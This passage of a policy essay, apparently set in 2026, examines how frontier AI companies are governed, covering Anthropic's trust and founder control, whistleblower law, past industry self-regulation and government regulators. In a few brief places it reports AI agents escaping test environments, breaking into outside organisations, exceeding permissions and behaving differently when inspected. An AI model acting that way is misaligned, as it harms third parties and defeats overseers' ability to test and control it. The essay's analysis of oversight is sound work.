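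Under the company's charter at that time, nobody could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one without the Trust's consent. But a separate agreement governs the Trust, and Anthropic hasn't published it. The original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without asking the trustees. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust in the structure Anthropic chose for its stock market listing. The trustees can therefore resist an outside investor, but perhaps not the people whose commitment they are supposed to guarantee. The founders would lose credibility, and possibly some staff, by overruling the trustees, but they wouldn't have to pay anybody or win a court case.

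In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School found only three companies that had ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They were OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose arrangement with its parent company, Unilever, collapsed in a dispute over political activism. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they don't support the idea that such guardians usually win.

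### Independent directors

An independent director has no job at the company and can in principle tell the chief executive that a model isn't ready. The White House Accord depends on a committee of such directors, but whoever elects them can easily replace them. The directors also need to understand what management tells them. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) names the members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know a lot about testing hazardous products before selling them. Neither man is an AI researcher, so they will depend on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to tell them what a model might do.

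Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The Trust was meant to make the board more independent, but it has also excused Anthropic from a standard safeguard of independence.

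### Protection for whistleblowers

Directors and trustees can act only on problems they hear about, and employees often learn of those problems first. Vox reported in May 2024 that staff leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them.

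The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal. California's frontier AI law has filled part of this gap since January 2026. It forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a serious danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with such risks, which excludes contractors and many engineers. It also doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

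Legal protection for employees who report problems is the only device discussed here that a company can't repeal, because only lawmakers can. A company can still weaken it in practice by letting fewer people see the worrying results, but staff who don't know about a fault can't help to fix it. The law also can't protect an employee from colleagues who resent losing money over what she reported.

### What the stock market listing changes

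Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it had raised more than $100 billion. The seven founders jointly control one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the arrangement would last as long as three of them kept a minimum holding. Ordinary investors can't outvote the founders or the Trust. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that investors must simply have faith in the founders.

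That objection is about fairness to investors, but for safety it matters more that founder control blocks shareholder pressure in both directions. Shareholders can't force Anthropic to release a model that the founders want to hold back, but they also can't force it to take a danger seriously. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recalls that Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Founder control stops other people from overriding the founders' present intentions, but the founders can still change their own minds, which is the problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

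The listing does give outsiders one new way to influence the company. Shareholders in an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to sue over the balance between profit and public purpose. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough, so a safety campaign with a rich donor could now sue. An investor who thinks the company spends too much on safety could also sue, and judges would be reluctant to overrule the directors in either lawsuit.

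Listing also makes it riskier to mislead the public, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic was careful to write that it couldn't assure investors it would achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity, and thezvi reads the filing as saying that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining therefore went slightly further than investors had reason to expect.

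Anthropic could afford to sell nothing new for some months, but a pause of several years could ruin it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within a year, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing. But it would struggle to pay the remaining $825 billion without enormous growth.

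The employees can sell up to 10% of their shares immediately but must keep most of the rest for up to 180 days. So until about May 2027, many of the people best placed to notice a dangerous model have much of their wealth in shares that could fall sharply if they reported it.

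## What happened when other dangerous industries regulated themselves?

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee can each restrain only one company. An industry can also try to restrain all its members, so that the careful ones don't fall behind. In the example of companies A and B, the two would agree on a penalty for racing and impose it on each other. American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have tried something similar. Investment banks once volunteered for government supervision, and biologists paused some of their own experiments.

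### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In 1979, badly designed instruments and poor emergency training turned a fairly minor cooling fault at Three Mile Island into a partial meltdown. Only one company ran the plant, but the whole industry suffered. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. That December, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make all their plants safer. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because a mistake at one badly run plant could ruin the companies that ran theirs well.

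INPO relies mainly on inspection by peers. Roughly every two years, a team that includes engineers on loan from other operators visits a plant, watches people work and compares their methods with best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It reveals the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run company has to face the others, whose business he is endangering. A bad grade also costs the company money, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

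The public doesn't see the grades or the inspection reports. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with the inspectors, but outsiders then have to trust INPO's judgement. They have some reason to, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, can order any of them to close. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

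The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tested this arrangement. According to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, published by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the NRC charged no violation. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO's president wrote a scathing assessment of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, whose two most senior executives soon left. The plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

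INPO recognised the decline more than two years before the shutdown, and it rightly blamed the company's management as well as the sleeping operators. But its warnings didn't fix the plant in that time. The company changed its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant and every idle day was costing it money.

INPO's inspectors could also miss serious damage. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had stopped it. The operator later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the reactor and agreed to pay $28 million. Peer inspectors visit a plant for a couple of weeks and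 rely on its staff for much of their information, so a company that deceives its regulator can probably deceive them too.

The industry's overall record is nevertheless good. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which suggest that something has gone wrong, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and the operators had learned from the accident itself. The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence than the fall in shutdowns, because meltdowns were already rare.

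### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

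Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled any for this when King and Lenox wrote.

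King and Lenox tested whether gentle pressure was enough to improve companies' behaviour. Optimists thought companies would shame laggards at meetings, adopt new values and teach each other better methods. Sceptics expected bad companies to join for the reputation and then do little, because membership would make it harder for outsiders to tell them apart from the rest.

Under American law, the Environmental Protection Agency has collected reports from factories on their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release each year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or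 below that amount.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies that didn't. In the simpler of two analyses, they also improved more slowly than non-members after joining. That gap was not statistically significant in the other analysis, which accounted for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox therefore warn against asserting too strongly that the programme did harm, but neither analysis showed that joining reduced members' pollution.

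The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. It improved faster after 1990, but only because non-members sped up, while members improved no faster than before. Non-members may have sped up because Responsible Care drew campaigners' attention to them. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully, and so only looked dirtier at the start.

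Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes its effect hard to measure. A company that finds it hard to cut pollution may join to get help, and a simple comparison would then wrongly attribute its slow progress to Responsible Care. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow Chemical to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana, so if its pollution then changes relative to similar plants, membership is more likely to be the cause. This method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread from Dow's New Jersey plant to its Louisiana one, an assumption they checked with statistical tests.

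A study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, did not reduce pollution per employee, a proxy for pollution per unit of output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to comparable non-members. The average for all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining the programme would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), a later version of the study with 3,278 plants, was also unfavourable to the programme.

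Responsible Care looks better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants, and their results favoured the programme. The difference makes sense if companies follow voluntary codes mainly where doing so benefits them. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

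The chemical industry has since changed Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to Lenox's research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that from 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

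Certification answers one of the main criticisms, because companies no longer assess themselves. We therefore can't use studies of earlier years to judge how well the programme works now. But a certificate for a management system shows that a company has the right procedures, and a company can have those and still pollute a great deal. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that an AI company's four layers of control exist, as the White House Accord requires, will not have shown that they can contain a model like Mythos 5.

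### The banks that volunteered for supervision

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal authority over investment banks' brokerages, which trade securities for customers, but not over the parent companies, where much of the risk had moved. In 2004 it offered to let a brokerage use the bank's own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed to absorb losses, if the parent company agreed to SEC supervision of the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all accepted.

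In *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference*, SEC chairman Christopher Cox (2008) gave one reason why the banks joined the SEC's voluntary supervision programme. He explained that the European Union had begun to require supervision of whole financial groups, either at home or in Europe. The banks preferred the SEC, so they joined under some compulsion from abroad.

In March 2008, lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns. Its pool of cash and easily sold assets shrank from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days, and JP Morgan bought the bank that weekend with the Federal Reserve's support. Yet Bear had met the programme's requirements. Its capital was above the Federal Reserve's threshold for a "well-capitalized" bank, and the SEC's rules were meant to ensure it could survive for a year without unsecured loans. The rules assumed that a bank could always borrow against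 good collateral, but lenders refused to make even those loans.

In May, Cox still gave the programme some credit because it had given the SEC its first view of the risks in the banks' unregulated businesses, and the Federal Reserve had used the SEC's information during the rescue. But in September, Cox (2008), in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, declared that "voluntary regulation does not work" and said that the programme was ending. He argued that it was flawed from the start because banks could withdraw whenever they liked, which weakened the SEC's authority over them. The programme also had little left to supervise, since Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to the Federal Reserve's supervision.

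Cox's explanation was convenient for the SEC because it put most of the blame on the law, but the SEC's internal watchdog also blamed the staff. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) reports that staff knew Bear's holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond the bank's own limits, but made no effort to have Bear reduce them. Staff also knew that Bear was heavily in debt, that it had too few people managing mortgage risk, and that those people seemed too close to the traders. The SEC had admitted Bear to the programme before finishing its inspection. It also let the banks' own audit staff do critical work that, under its rule, outside auditors were supposed to do.

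The watchdog did not claim that any of this caused Bear's collapse, and SEC officials disputed some of its recommendations. Cox and the watchdog may both be right. Supervisors are less likely to push a bank hard if it can opt out of supervision, but these supervisors didn't push hard even when they saw the danger.

Making the programme compulsory might not have saved Bear either. Cox said bank regulators worldwide used the same inadequate measures, including those whose banks couldn't opt out. The watchdog added that the SEC's programme may have met all its own criteria for success, because none of them concerned how a bank's failure would affect the financial system. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness if they test for a fixed list of dangers. A developer can pass every test and still suffer a failure that the people who wrote the list didn't imagine, as OpenAI did when a hacking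 evaluation became a real attack.

### The biologists who stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. No law required researchers to comply, but as far as anyone knows, they did.

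About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They replaced it with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits.

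In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Scientists who broke them could lose grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980.

This is probably the best example of people voluntarily stopping dangerous work. The researchers themselves raised the alarm, and they stopped before any accident had happened. But we can't credit the pause with preventing a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years.

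Biologists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments, so they had plenty of other work to do. Hardly any companies stood to lose money, since Genentech, which pioneered commercial genetic engineering, was not founded until 1976. Biologists who waited mainly risked losing credit for a discovery, and they could see that their rivals were waiting too. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of purchases that it can pay for only if it keeps growing.

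The Asilomar organisers also kept the agenda narrow, concentrating on accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Scientists mostly decided for themselves which risks were acceptable. But in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on some of the work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### When a promise changes what a company does

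These four cases differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered, but larger studies can help. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when facilities that had promised to police themselves complied better with the law.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Self-regulation worked worst where the public most needed it, because facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

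Close watching helps but threats don't. Short and Toffel think that many organisations have some wish to do the right thing, which a regulator can encourage or undermine. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment may feel that it has done enough once the threat has passed. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can also provide "another set of eyeballs". The results don't mean that regulators can do without penalties, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their evidence comes from facilities whose legal duties were already clear, whereas most of what AI companies have promised is not yet a clear legal duty.

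If these findings carry over to AI, the timing of the White House Accord is a bad sign, because several of the companies that signed it were under investigation at the time. The 2023 safety frameworks look better in this respect, but several companies weakened them, and no one outside the companies was watching closely enough to see whether the companies were following them.

In the Tuck School of Business article, King gives a similar list of what effective programmes have in common, but puts more weight on outside pressure. These programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and they have someone impartial check compliance. They also have a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change.

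### How frontier AI compares

| | Nuclear operators (INPO) | Responsible Care before certification | SEC's bank programme | DNA moratorium | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes, a few dozen operators | No, about 180 companies | Yes, five banks | Fairly few laboratories | Yes at the frontier, but makers of open models are outside |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Strong in a panic | Strong | Moderate |
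| Measurable performance | Yes, though inspectors missed Davis-Besse | Yes for pollution, but the codes set no targets | Yes, but the measures missed the main danger | Precautions yes, danger no | No settled measure |
| Power to punish | Yes, through grades, premiums and peer pressure | On paper only | Weak, because banks could leave | None at first, then loss of grants | None under the accord |
| Regulator ready to step in | Yes, one that could close a plant | Yes for pollution law, but not for the codes | Not for the parent companies | The NIH, for work it funded | Some state and European law, but no federal agency that can halt a model |
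| Outcome | Mostly good | No fall in pollution, but fewer accidents | Failed | Worked for a short pause | – |

Having few members is not enough to make self-regulation work, because the SEC's programme had the fewest and failed. A shared reputation isn't enough either, because, as King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of what the members do. INPO had both advantages, but it also had experienced inspectors and a regulator that could close a plant.

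The nuclear industry is an attractive comparison for AI because a few AI companies hold most of the expertise and one company's mistake could hurt them all. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) discusses the damage that an "AI Three Mile Island" would do to the whole industry's reputation. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the comparison. According to Live Science, Elon Musk has suggested peer review before companies release advanced models, and Demis Hassabis wants a standards body for AI. Bhardwaj proposes that developers evaluate each other's models, share safety information securely and let independent auditors check compliance, with the state as a "background enforcer".

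The incidents of 2026 suggest that requiring AI developers to warn each other could do some good. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, although OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet in late May. If OpenAI had been obliged to warn its peers then, as a nuclear operator is expected to share news of a serious fault, Anthropic might have searched in June. That would have been too late to prevent the break-ins of January and April, but other developers could have checked their own test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

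But AI companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators did. When INPO began, most operators were regional monopolies whose prices the state controlled, so an engineer could help another company's plant without losing customers for his own. An engineer from OpenAI who inspected Anthropic would see methods that OpenAI could copy, so Anthropic would have good reason to hide them. Trout says AI companies are in an "existential race" for market share. American competition law also limits how severely rivals can punish each other, which King and Lenox give as one reason why Responsible Care lacked strong sanctions.

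It is also doubtful that an accident at one AI company would yet do much harm to the others. Nuclear power lost a great deal of public support after Three Mile Island, an accident that killed nobody at the time. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion less than four months after admitting that its models had broken into three organisations. A much worse accident might frighten AI companies into regulating themselves, as Three Mile Island did nuclear operators, but it would be better to act before one happens. Even then, some important developers might be left out. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, but a body formed by the leading American laboratories wouldn't automatically include Chinese developers or the many people who modify open models after release.

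The hardest problem is the lack of a settled measure of safe operation for AI. INPO could compare roughly a hundred reactors of a few types, count their emergency shutdowns and tell a chief executive that his plant was among the worst. An AI industry body could start by counting how often agents exceed their permissions per million hours of work. But the companies would have to agree on what counts, and their agents do such different work that a higher rate might only mean harder tasks. A company with better monitoring would also find more violations and look worse than one that monitored less, much as Responsible Care's members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. And an AI system, unlike a chemical plant, can behave differently when it detects that it is being inspected.

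Compulsory reporting could improve some of this. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. They thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no comparable reporting requirement, and the table of incidents in 2026 depends heavily on what they chose to publish.

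A measure would still be of limited use unless someone could act on it. INPO found problems at Peach Bottom in 1984 but couldn't make the company deal with them until the NRC shut the plant down. If an American AI industry body found a developer as badly run, it could appeal to the developer's board, customers or the press, but no federal agency could order the developer to stop.

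## Can governments be trusted to do it instead?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close Peach Bottom because Congress had given it the power to close plants. An AI regulator would need a similar power, but it would also have to notice the danger, report it honestly and act even when an important industry objected. Regulators have an advantage over developers because they don't sell the product, but they can still lack the competence, honesty or commitment to do this.

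### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek regulation. They want things only the state can provide, such as limits on new competitors, and politicians want votes and money. He concluded that regulation is usually "designed and operated primarily" for the industry's benefit.

Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one company and costs each of 100 million voters $2. The voters lose twice what the company gains, but few of them will fight over $2, while the company can afford lobbyists. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

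The theory fits rules that keep competitors out, so it gives some support to Sacks' complaint about the big AI developers' proposals. But it can't explain every regulatory decision, because Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 even though most of the large ones objected.

A milder form of capture can happen without lobbying. An honest regulator who knows less than the industry has to ask it for data, hire its former staff and learn from its experts, and may come to see problems as the industry does. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. AI regulators are especially exposed to it because nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model works or has worked for a developer.

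### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, a regulator formally relies on the companies it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, must approve every new airliner design, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

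The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX in September 2020. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test result. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more scrutiny and more pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

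The FAA did no better after the first crash. It calculated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Before the crashes, the FAA lacked competence because it didn't understand what MCAS could do. After the first crash, it knew enough to ground the planes but didn't, so it lacked commitment too.

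Still, delegation is hard to avoid. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. U.S. airlines also went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, flying many aircraft that the FAA had certified with manufacturers' help. A government with a few dozen AI specialists would have to delegate far more than the FAA did, and it would be checking systems that even their developers can't predict.

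### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO.

The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators let TEPCO deal with the problem in its own time and didn't make the risk public. In the 1990s, when officials considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, they asked the operators to draft the reasons this was unnecessary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered new precautions that the commission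 thought might have prevented the accident. Japan's main nuclear regulator knew about these precautions but didn't pass them on to TEPCO.

That regulator's officials worked for the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Hindsight may make the warnings look clearer than they were. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence, finding that they couldn't reasonably have foreseen such a tsunami. But even if the risk was uncertain, the regulator was wrong to ask the industry to write its arguments for it.

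### Banks that measured their own risk

A regulator can also go wrong by relying on a company's measurements. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank had to hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted loans. For €100 million of loans, it needed €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100% and €4 million at a weight of 50%. Banks could use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default, and those estimates helped set the weights.

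*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines how German banks used this freedom. Supervisors had to approve the models, and banks switched to them one loan portfolio at a time. So for several years, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans and on a standard formula for others. The economists could compare the two groups of loans within the same bank and year, which matters because the financial crisis hit both.

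Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans where a low estimate saved them capital, yet those loans defaulted more often. In a 2016 version of the study, the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The gap was larger at banks that had more to gain from low estimates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported, although honest forecasting error could explain some of the gap.

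A frontier developer faces a similar temptation if its own tests decide which safeguards it must pay for. Supervisors had approved the banks' models and still missed the problem, partly because defaults are rare and one year's figures are weak evidence. As with the interest rates, a regulator could compare what a company tells it with what the company tells people it does business with. For example, an AI regulator could ask why a model scored modestly in its safety tests when the developer advertises it to investors as a brilliant researcher.

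### Why drug approval works better

Drug regulators also depend on companies to fund and run trials, and they have to judge products that nobody fully understands. The United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still argue about how it works.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can judge a drug without an explanation of how it works because it requires a fair comparison. In the standard large trial, patients are randomly assigned to receive either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which. The company must say in advance what result would count as success, which makes it much harder to steer the outcome. The FDA can also reanalyse the data on individual patients itself. The company can't sell the drug until it has made its case.

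Pfizer's torcetrapib shows why the last and largest stage of drug testing matters. The drug raised "good" cholesterol as intended, and experts expected it to save lives. Pfizer had reportedly spent about $800 million on it. In December 2006 the company stopped a trial of some 15,000 patients because 82 people taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Only around one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

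The FDA makes mistakes too. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that now fund much of its drug review, and in return the FDA has agreed to review drugs by set deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Other critics complain that the FDA is too slow and that patients die waiting for drugs to be approved.

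The FDA has already applied some of its methods to AI, but only to narrow systems. Rost rates its regulation of AI medical devices, which is separate from drug approval, as strong on accountability and the power to correct mistakes. He particularly likes a scheme in which a manufacturer agrees in advance how a device may change and which changes will trigger a new review. But staff cuts of about 15% have strained the agency, its checks are weaker once a device is on sale, and by early 2025 it had authorised no device based on generative AI.

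A frontier model would be harder to judge than a drug because, unlike a pill, it can detect that it is being tested and can change after approval. A large drug trial can also take years, whereas developers replace their models within months. An AI agent can harm strangers while its developer is still testing it, so a regulator that stepped in only when the developer applied for a licence to sell would have been too late to prevent the break-ins of 2026. The FDA avoids this problem by requiring companies to get permission before they test a drug on people.

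### Who oversees AI now

America has the leading developers but a very small government body to test their models. This is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic raised more than 10,000 times CAISSI's budget in its share offering. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year loan. The think tank IFP considers even that too little for the center's tasks.

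The centre has talented staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But in April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by November officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might soften or suppress its findings to please the industry.

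The centre's official mandate is also awkward. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and assigns it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Like Japan's nuclear regulator, it belongs to a department whose main purpose is economic growth. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it elsewhere for this reason.

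CAISI's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but in May the Commerce Department removed details of them from its website without explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better equipped. It reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the institute found, but none that the American centre found. However, the institute lost control of a test of Mythos 5, which shows that good funding doesn't guarantee safe testing.

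Funding affects what the UK institute can detect. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's hacking ability. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

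The institute's greater weakness is its lack of authority. It can't make a company hand over a model or delay a release, so Rost rates its ability to correct developers as "failing". If a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Ministers created the institute by their own decision and could close it the same way.

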